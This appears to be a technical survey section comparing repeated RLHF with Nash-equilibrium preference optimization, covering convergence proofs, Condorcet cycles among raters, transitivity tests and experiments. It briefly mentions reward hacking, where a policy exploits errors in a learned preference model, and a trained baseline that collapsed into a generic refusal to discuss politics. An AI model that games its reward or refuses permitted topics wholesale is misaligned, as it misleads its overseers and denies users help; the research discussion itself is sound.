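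The game's policy converges to the Condorcet winner under repeated updates because of a bound in the previous section. If a Condorcet winner beats every rival with probability at least 1/2 + δ, one round multiplies its odds by at least e^(δ/τ), so k rounds multiply them by at least e^(kδ/τ), which grows without limit for any τ. This holds for any Condorcet winner in μ's support, and under Bradley–Terry without ties that winner is the highest-reward response.

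If several responses tie for the highest reward, both sequences keep μ's relative probabilities for them and converge to the same mixture, as the two methods do when τ goes to zero.

### Why each round brings the game closer to a Nash policy

Without a Condorcet winner, we need a different argument. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) base the algorithm in *COMAL* on the proximal-point method, an old optimization technique that replaces one hard problem with a series of penalized ones, each centered on the previous solution.

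Let ρ be the reference in some round, π the solution of that round's game, and ν any Nash policy of the game without a penalty, restricted to responses that μ can produce. The previous section gave an exact formula for how often any policy beats the equilibrium policy. Applied to ν and rearranged, it becomes

KL(ν, π) = KL(ν, ρ) − KL(π, ρ) − (P(ν ≻ π) − 1/2)/τ.

A Nash policy wins at least half the time against anything, so the last term can only reduce the right-hand side. This leaves the inequality that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove:

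KL(ν, π) ≤ KL(ν, ρ) − KL(π, ρ).

Each round that changes the policy moves it strictly closer to every Nash policy. This is true for every τ, so developers don't have to shrink the penalty over time.

Getting closer in every round doesn't by itself guarantee convergence. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove convergence assuming that some Nash policy ν gives every response in μ's support a positive probability. Adding the inequality over all rounds shows that the changes KL(μ_k, μ_{k−1}) have a finite sum, so they shrink to zero. No response's probability can shrink to zero, because KL(ν, μ_k) would then become infinite. At a limit point of the sequence, another round changes nothing, so every response has the same win probability against that policy. These probabilities average 1/2, so each equals 1/2 and the limit point is a Nash policy. Taking this limit point as ν then shows that the whole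 sequence converges to it.

Strict Bradley–Terry preferences violate the assumption, since their only Nash policy puts all its probability on one response. The odds argument above covers that case. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) state that convergence holds for any starting policy that gives every response some probability, with no condition on the Nash policies.

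We can reach the same conclusion by extending the argument above. By a standard theorem on symmetric zero-sum games, there is a Nash policy ν that strictly beats every response it never gives. The exact equation bounds the sum of P(ν ≻ μ_k) − 1/2 over all rounds, so it also bounds the total probability that the sequence gives to those responses. Their probabilities shrink fast enough that the rest of the argument still holds, with errors that have a finite sum. None of these responses can beat the limit more than half the time, because its probability would then eventually grow instead of shrinking. The limit is therefore a Nash policy.

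If a Nash policy gives every response positive probability, the sequence reaches the Nash policy closest to μ, which is also the one that a single game selects as τ goes to zero. In that case, every response wins exactly half the time against every Nash policy, so the last term of the exact equation is zero. Each round then reduces the divergence from every Nash policy by the same amount, KL(π, ρ), so the one closest to μ at the start stays closest.

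### Where cycles separate the two sequences

In the earlier three-response cycle with μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and τ = 0.1, C has the highest reward if developers fit the reward to comparisons of responses from μ. Repeated RLHF then converges to always giving C, which loses to B.

The repeated game gives a policy of about (0.475, 0.174, 0.352) after one round and (0.337, 0.217, 0.447) after two. The divergence of the even mixture from the current policy falls from 0.145 to 0.082 and then to 0.043. The sequence overshoots in C's favor but spirals in toward the even mixture. In this example, two rounds at τ = 0.1 give a different policy from one round at τ = 0.05, which gives about (0.388, 0.224, 0.388).

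The separation depends on RLHF keeping its original reward. If developers collect new comparisons from each policy and refit the reward to them, the reward changes too. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues tried this with DPO on three responses that beat each other in a cycle. In each round the policy settled almost entirely on one response, and the next round's data favored the response that beats it, so the policy kept switching.

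### One step of self-play is not enough

Solving each game fully is expensive, and it is tempting to take a single step per round instead. The policy then plays against its current self:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

This update is known as multiplicative weights. With η = 1/τ, the only difference from a full round is that the opponent is the old policy π_t instead of the new one. In RLHF with a fixed reward, the reward doesn't depend on the opponent, so a round is exactly one multiplicative-weights step.

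In the game the distinction can decide whether training converges. Suppose a Nash policy ν gives every response some probability. Then ν ties with every policy, and substituting the update into the divergence gives

KL(ν, π_{t+1}) = KL(ν, π_t) + log Σ π_t(y) exp(η (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)).

The average of P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 over π_t is zero, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm is never negative. It is zero only if π_t is already a Nash policy. Each step therefore moves the policy further from ν.

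In the three-response cycle, we can compare the two procedures near the even mixture. To first order, a full round at penalty weight τ multiplies the distance by

1/√(1 + 1/(108τ²)),

while a single step with η = 1/τ multiplies it by the inverse of that number. At τ = 0.1 the factors are about 0.72 and 1.39. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues show this in a preference cycle among three responses, with two win probabilities of 0.9 and one of 0.8. The Nash policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Multiplicative weights circled without converging, as did repeated IPO, which is the same update apart from sampling error. Their own method reached the Nash policy.

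Under Bradley–Terry, single steps also converge to the highest-reward response, because that response is dominant and its odds rise at every step. Solving each game fully matters only when preferences don't follow that model.

### Methods and their guarantees

As in fictitious play, the average of the self-play policies can approach a Nash policy even when the policies themselves cycle. Researchers have recently sought last-iterate convergence, in which the policies converge, not just their average.

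#### Iterative Nash Policy Optimization

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, keep the original reference and stabilize self-play with it. Their method, INPO, updates the policy by

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

Staying near π_t keeps the updates stable, and the factor containing μ pulls the policy back toward the reference. INPO updates the policy by regression on pairs sampled from π_t, so it needs only a label for the preferred response in each pair, not estimates of win probabilities.

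With step sizes that shrink over time, the guarantee is

KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)),

where C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, and B limits the size of every log-ratio to μ during training. Zhang and colleagues assume such a limit. If training starts at μ and every update is exact, the limit holds automatically with B = 1/τ, because each update averages the old log-ratios with win probabilities divided by τ. Then C = 1, and the bound has the same form as the one for Nash-MD.

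INPO's target is still π_τ, so INPO alone doesn't restore the coincidence. But it can solve the game within each round of a method that updates the reference policy, and COMAL uses it that way.

#### COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization

For a fixed reference, each self-play step in COMAL multiplies the divergence from the regularized Nash policy by at most 1 − ητ/2, if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). With the largest allowed η, this bound guarantees that the divergence halves within almost 11,000 steps at τ = 0.008 and within two at τ = 1. A larger τ therefore makes each regularized game faster to solve, but each round of updating the reference then makes less progress. In the three-response cycle, halving the distance to the even mixture takes about 150 rounds at τ = 1 and only two or three at τ = 0.1.

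Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) has the same two levels. Each inner step shrinks the divergence by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ) when η is small enough. MPO replaces the reference after a set number of steps because developers can't easily tell when a language model has reached an equilibrium. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that, even if the inner problems are solved only approximately, the final policy's largest possible loss margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds. But the theorem assumes a smooth penalty, and KL divergence is not smooth where probabilities approach zero, as those of all other responses must when the Nash policy gives only one response.

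Both papers report gains from updating the reference policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for safety. GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting model in 52% of comparisons after one round of self-play and 80% after three. A version with a fixed reference did clearly worse.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 42 iterations and updated the reference after the first 12. Their best checkpoint beat the best INPO checkpoint in 51.3% of comparisons. When they changed the reference, they also increased the penalty that keeps each step small, so this narrow margin may not come from the new reference alone. Neither experiment searched for the policy most likely to beat the trained one, which would be a more direct test of closeness to a Nash policy.

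#### Optimistic multiplicative weights

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) avoids both the penalty and the inner games. Optimistic multiplicative weights keeps a base policy b_t and a playing policy π_t. It uses the win probabilities from the last step to guess the next opponent, and then corrects the base once it has the new ones:

π_t(y) ∝ b_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t−1})),

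b_{t+1}(y) ∝ b_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The guess approximates a full round, in which the policy is updated against its own successor. If some Nash policy gives every response a positive probability and η is below 1, the divergence from the limiting Nash policy eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, which is called "linear convergence" in optimization.

The assumption is restrictive because such a Nash policy has to tie with every response, which rules out a Condorcet winner whenever there is more than one response. When the number of responses is even, the assumption also fails for almost all preferences, because a typical antisymmetric matrix of even size is invertible and a policy that ties with every response would make it singular. The theorem's waiting time before fast convergence begins grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the limiting policy. With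 N responses, ε is at most 1/N, so the bound has no practical use when the responses are whole texts.

In simulated games with 10 and 100 responses, the optimistic method did better than its competitors. MPO failed to converge in these games with ten inner steps per round, possibly because ten were too few. The paper includes no test on a language model.

### What the moving reference gives up

In repeated training, τ limits only how far the policy can move in each round. After k rounds, the probability of a response can be up to e^(k/τ) times its original value, and this limit disappears as k grows. In the earlier example, a 60-token summary has probability e^(−55) under μ. If that summary is the Condorcet winner, the final policy always gives it, so the policy's KL divergence from the original model is 55. The original model then affects only which responses are possible and, sometimes,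 how the final policy divides probability among equally good ones.

But the penalty was meant to keep the policy close to that model. Zhang and colleagues say this helps to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting errors in the learned preference model. Repeated training removes that protection, so the policy can reach responses on which the preference model has little or no data.

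Response length gives some evidence of the risk. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the KL penalty helped control response length. When Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues ran repeated IPO without a penalty for moving away from the original model, outputs quickly grew longer, and after the first pass through the data, IPO's win rate fell behind those of the other iterative methods.

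Developers can limit the drift by stopping early. For RLHF with a fixed reward, stopping after k rounds is exactly the same as using a penalty weight of τ/k from the start. Stopping early has a similar effect in the game, but the policy has not yet reached the Nash policy, and under Bradley–Terry it still differs from the RLHF policy after the same number of rounds.

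## Do real preferences meet the conditions?

Without a penalty, the two methods agree when the raters as a group have a Condorcet winner that also does best on average against the sampled responses. Bradley–Terry preferences without ties always meet this condition. There are good reasons to expect groups of people to depart from Bradley–Terry, but it is harder to show that they do so in a way that makes the two methods disagree.

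### Groups of consistent raters

A group need not follow Bradley–Terry even if each of its members does. Suppose three equally large groups of raters have these rewards:

| Group | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2 by 2 units, and group 2 prefers y2 to y1 by 4. The probability that a random rater chooses y1 over y2 is therefore

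(σ(2) + σ(−4) + σ(2))/3 ≈ (0.881 + 0.018 + 0.881)/3 ≈ 0.593.

By symmetry, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1 equally often, so the population has a Condorcet cycle that no reward can reproduce.

The average reward is 2 for every response, so a population whose choices depended linearly on reward would be indifferent. The cycle appears because the logistic function flattens out. Group 2's gap of 4 is twice the others', but it moves the group's choices only slightly further from an even split than a gap of 2 would. If we divide all the rewards by four, the gaps fall where the function is almost straight, and each majority shrinks to 0.505. A population with weak preferences therefore comes close to following the Bradley–Terry model, with the raters' average reward as its reward.

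Raters can also differ without affecting the choice of policy. If they all follow Bradley–Terry and share a favorite response, that response does better than any other against every opponent, for each rater and therefore for the group. It is dominant, so both methods select it under any sampling distribution. Suppose half the raters have rewards of 6, 3 and 0 for y1, y2 and y3, and the other half are indifferent. Then y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3 about 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, y1 would then beat y3 88% of the time, but it does so only 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry doesn't fit the group's preferences, but both methods still select y1.

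### A minority with strong preferences

The example from Vojnović in which three models average one another's policies can also describe a population of raters. A quarter of them have rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3 for y0, y1 and y2, and the rest have rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. As before, average reward favors y0, but the population's preferences lead to a different choice:

| Probability that the row response wins | against y0 | against y1 | against y2 |
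|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 0.500 | 0.451 | 0.532 |
| y1 | 0.549 | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| y2 | 0.468 | 0.427 | 0.500 |

Here y1 is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always gives it. RLHF normally fits one reward to everyone's comparisons rather than averaging the raters' own rewards. Since y1 has the largest entry in every column, it also has the highest fitted reward, whichever responses developers sample more often. RLHF and the Nash method therefore both choose y1, but the average-reward maximizer does not.

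The disagreement depends on the size of the minority. y0 has the higher average reward once the minority exceeds one seventh of the population, but it becomes the Condorcet winner only above about 32%. If the minority is one third of the raters, y0 beats y1 with probability 0.512 and all three approaches select it. Strengthening the minority's preference would hardly lower the 32% threshold, because these raters already choose y0 over y1 in about 399 of 400 comparisons.

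To maximize average reward, developers would have to fit a separate reward for each group and trust the scale of those rewards. A Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently raters choose one response over another, but a rater may choose very consistently and still care little about the difference.

### How likely is a cycle among many responses?

Liu and colleagues ask how often cycles arise when m raters each rank the same n responses. They use the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight λ. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. When all weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

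Suppose there are at least three raters and the weights stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a Condorcet cycle is then at least

1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of raters and the limits on the weights.

We can see why by dividing the n responses into separate groups of three. Under the Luce model, how raters order one group is independent of how they order another. Three raters with random rankings produce a cycle in a given group with probability 1/18, so the probability that no group has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). With 300 responses, this is about 0.3%, so there is almost certainly a cycle.

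A cycle among three responses doesn't matter to the Nash policy if a fourth response beats them all. The probability of a Condorcet winner is therefore more relevant. Liu and colleagues show that it falls in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The probability falls as 1/√n for three raters, as n^(−2/3) for five, and as 1/n for any even number. Sauermann (2022) had already found this rate for odd m when all rankings are equally likely.

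A rough calculation explains the exponent. Let l = ⌈m/2⌉ be the number of raters needed to stop one response from beating another. If a response is in the top fraction u of every ranking, a typical rival ranks above it for l raters with probability of order u^l. For the response to beat all n rivals, u^l must be around 1/n or less, so u can be at most around n^(−1/l). A given response is in the top fraction u for all m raters with probability u^m. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that one exists is around n · u^m = n^(1 − m/l).

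For three raters with random rankings, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches 2.78/√n as the number of responses n grows. It is about 26% with 100 responses and 2.8% with 10,000.

#### The cycles come from finite panels

These results hold the number of raters fixed as the number of responses grows. If we instead fix the responses and let the number of raters grow, the preferences become exactly Bradley–Terry. To find the probability that a Luce rater ranks y above y', consider the first moment at which the rater picks either of them. The rater picks y at that moment with probability

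λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y')) = σ(log λ(y) − log λ(y')).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ. The population the raters come from therefore has no Condorcet cycle, and if a single response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner. The cycles arise because a small panel is an imperfect sample of that population.

If the best response has a clear lead, the panel needs to grow only slowly with the number of responses. Suppose the best response has 1.5 times the weight of every other response, so that it wins 60% of comparisons in the population. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 380 raters are enough to make it the panel's Condorcet winner among 20 responses with 99% probability. About 33,000 raters would be enough for all 50,000^60 possible texts of 60 tokens, though no one could rank so many texts. With a panel of three from the same population,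 the probability of a Condorcet winner among so many responses would be close to zero.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences. That follows if developers want to respect the panel's own majorities, as they might for a committee of three. If the panel is a sample from a larger population, then under the Luce model a reward captures the preferences perfectly, and a cycle in the panel is a reason to collect more data. The three groups with rotated rewards are different because their cycle remains no matter how many raters there are.

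### Separating noise from a stable cycle

Most comparison data contain few labels per pair, so some cycles appear by chance. If a different rater labels each of the three pairs in the running example once, the labels form a cycle 10.9% of the time, although the underlying preferences have a clear order. With three equally good responses, they form one 25% of the time. With the three groups above, which do have a cycle, the rate is 27.6%, barely higher than for equally good responses.

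The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds around any three responses multiply to 1, because the sum of the log-odds adds each reward once and subtracts it once. This makes the two possible cycles equally likely, at 5.5% each in the running example. For the three groups, 20.9% of the label sets form a cycle in one direction and 6.7% in the other. A consistent imbalance of this kind is evidence against Bradley–Terry.

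Knowing who gave each label also helps identify the source of a cycle. If the same rater from one of the three groups labels all three pairs, with independent errors, the labels form a cycle only 2.8% of the time. A large difference between this rate and the rate for pooled labels suggests that the cycle comes from disagreement among raters.

The same distinction applies to a single language model that answers the same question many times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's repeated choices can mix several consistent orderings, and that the pooled choices can then contain cycles. Its mixture model recovers the separate orderings from the pooled choices. A cycle in the pooled choices may therefore be stable even if no individual ordering contains one.

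#### What a statistical test can establish

Researchers usually test for cycles by assuming that preferences are transitive and looking for evidence against this. When the data are sparse, failing to find such evidence only weakly supports transitivity. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts by assuming that at least one set of three responses violates transitivity, and rejects this assumption only when the data are far enough from every such violation.

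For three responses, the test statistic measures how far the observed win rates are from the nearest set of preferences that violates transitivity. It must exceed about 4.23 to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. If the observed rates follow a consistent order, with each response beating every one below it 55% of the time, Toyoda's formula gives a minimum of about 420 comparisons per pair to reach that threshold. At 60%, the minimum is about 105. Toyoda's simulations used between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair, far more than typical preference datasets contain.

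A departure from Bradley–Terry is also easier to detect than a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits preferences into a part that a score for each response can explain and a cyclic remainder. If a score model fails to fit, the remainder is nonzero, but preferences become intransitive only when the remainder dominates the part explained by scores.

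With three responses and r1 > r2 > r3, we can write the log-odds of y1 over y2, y2 over y3 and y3 over y1 as

r1 − r2 + c, r2 − r3 + c and r3 − r1 + c.

Bradley–Terry holds only if c is zero. A cycle in this direction requires c to be larger than r1 − r3, the widest gap in the scores. If c is positive but smaller than that gap, Bradley–Terry fails, but y1 is still the Condorcet winner.

#### Why near-ties matter

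*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures how often a language model used as a judge breaks transitivity. It also adds a measure that reflects the size of the violation, because a simple count treats small and large violations alike. For example, if a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, the count treats a 49% chance of preferring A to C as just as serious a violation as a 0% chance.

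The 49% case has little effect on how often one policy beats another, since a policy that always gives A loses at most 51% of the time. But the Nash policy in that case is about (0.495, 0.010, 0.495), so it gives C almost half the time, although C always loses to B. If the chance of preferring A to C rises to 51%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always gives A. Two policies can therefore be practically equal in quality and still be very different distributions over responses. Distinguishing 49% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 10,000 comparisons of A and C.

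*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "fragile consensus". Its method chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over all preferences within a fixed statistical distance of the estimated ones. External language-model judges preferred its summaries to Nash-MD's in five of six settings. This suggests that errors in estimated preferences matter in practice, but it doesn't show how often real preferences contain cycles.

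### Measured cycles

Evidence of intransitive choices predates language models. Toyoda cites Tversky's 1969 psychology experiments and more recent work on e-sports, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study that found cycles in real-world preferences. These findings show that cycles occur, but they don't measure how common cycles are when people compare a language model's responses.

Pásztor and colleagues report one of the more direct measurements of cycles in preferences over language model responses. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each attribute, treated the five models as raters and decided each comparison by majority vote. For each validation prompt, they compared 20 responses, five from each of four language models. The majority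 preferences contained at least one cycle on 57% of the prompts.

| Cycles per prompt | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| none | 43% |
| 1 to 9 | 33% |
| 10 to 99 | 17% |
| 100 to 999 | 4% |
| 1,000 or more | 3% |

In this count, a cycle can have any length. Five raters who ranked 20 responses at random would produce, on average, about 79 cycles of length three, plus longer ones. The measured preferences are much more orderly. A prompt with a few cycles may also still have a Condorcet winner.

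The five raters here are learned reward models, not people, and their predictions agreed with the human ratings on 59% to 78% of validation pairs. Each model ranks the responses consistently, so all the cycles come from disagreement between attributes, as in the example with three groups. But errors in the models make the five rankings less alike, which can add cycles that the human ratings don't contain. Giving brevity the same vote as correctness also affects the result, and real raters might weigh the attributes very differently.

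There is more evidence on language models' own choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found that more capable ones produced fewer cycles. On choices based on Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences, which by itself reduces chance cycles.

Part of this pattern comes from position bias. If the options were shown in random order, a model that always chose the first one would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, despite having no preference between them. When *AI Revealed Preferences* leaves out the models with the strongest position bias, 14 remain and the correlation weakens to −0.60. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, weakens from −0.65 to −0.43 and is no longer statistically significant.

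Older language-model judges clearly violated transitivity. *ELSPR* (2025) cites studies that found significant violations even with GPT-4 and reports that six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results may overstate the problem for current judges. If developers replace human raters with a judge that has cyclic preferences, the preference game will contain those cycles whether or not people share them.

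### Do general preference models predict better?

Another way to look for departures from Bradley–Terry is to check whether a more flexible model predicts new comparisons better. The usual alternative is the General Preference Model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, which represents each response by a vector. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this model with Bradley–Terry. In the hybrid, the log-odds that y is preferred to y' are the difference in their rewards plus a cyclic term computed from their vectors.

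With two-dimensional vectors, the purely vector-based model can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. Each response beats only those whose vectors lie in the half-plane on one side of its own, but the vectors of a cycle surround the origin, so they can't all lie in one half-plane. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number of dimensions, the problem remains for some cycles. This matters for the Nash policy because a preference model with this limitation can fail to represent a Condorcet winner that exists in the data.

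On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, Huang and colleagues report that the hybrid consistently improves on both alternatives, for example by 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. They highlight its results on prompts with several equally good answers. However, the benchmark labels responses as correct or incorrect in advance, so a single reward could in principle rank them all correctly. The gain shows that the extra term helps with learning or generalization, but it does not measure cycles in preferences.

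A small gain in prediction would not rule out cycles either. In the population of three groups, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to uniformly sampled pairs gives every response the same reward, so it predicts each comparison no better than chance. A perfect preference model is still right only 59.3% of the time, and its average log loss, which training minimizes, is 0.676, compared with 0.693 for Bradley–Terry. In the earlier population where half the raters are indifferent, a perfect model improves the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy, because Bradley–Terry already predicts the more often preferred response in every comparison. Prediction scores are therefore a weak guide to whether RLHF and the Nash method lead to the same policy.

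### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues (2024) compared trained policies directly in a summarization experiment. The judge, PaLM 2 Large, preferred the best Nash-MD variant to the RLHF model with probability 0.598, but it preferred the self-play variant to the RLHF model with probability 0.489.

The choice of target alone doesn't easily explain the two results. Self-play, whose fixed point is the regularized Nash policy, did about as well as RLHF. The practical version of Nash-MD generally has a different fixed point, and the variant that clearly beat RLHF was the best of several that mixed different shares of the reference policy into the opponent.

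Another confound is that the reward and preference models were learned separately, which Munos and colleagues warn about. One model could have been more accurate than the other, or its errors could have been easier to exploit. Even if the raters followed Bradley–Terry exactly, two separately trained networks would imply somewhat different preferences, and that alone would make the resulting policies differ.

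If both methods had used the same Bradley–Terry preferences and τ and solved their problems exactly, the RLHF policy would have won more than half the time, as shown earlier. Nash-MD's advantage must therefore come from at least one departure from these conditions, such as the learned models, the penalty weights, imperfect optimization or preferences that don't follow Bradley–Terry. A cleaner experiment would use the reward model's own win probabilities as the payoff in the game. Zhang and Ranganath did this against a fixed opponent, but not in the full game.

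Pásztor and colleagues later obtained a similar figure with a language model of half a billion parameters. Nash-MD beat their RLHF baseline with an average score of 0.607, judged by the same majority vote of five attribute models that Nash-MD had used in training. The baseline maximized the average of the five rewards, so the comparison resembles the one between the average-reward maximizer and the Nash policy in Vojnović's example.

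The baseline's results fit this explanation. It beat the starting model 89% of the time on complexity and 85% on verbosity, where simpler and shorter responses count as better, but only 32% on helpfulness. When Pásztor and colleagues drew several responses per prompt, they found that the baseline had collapsed to a generic refusal to discuss politics. This collapse may account for much of the gap, so the result is weak evidence about how RLHF with a reward fitted to the majority's choices would compare with the Nash method.
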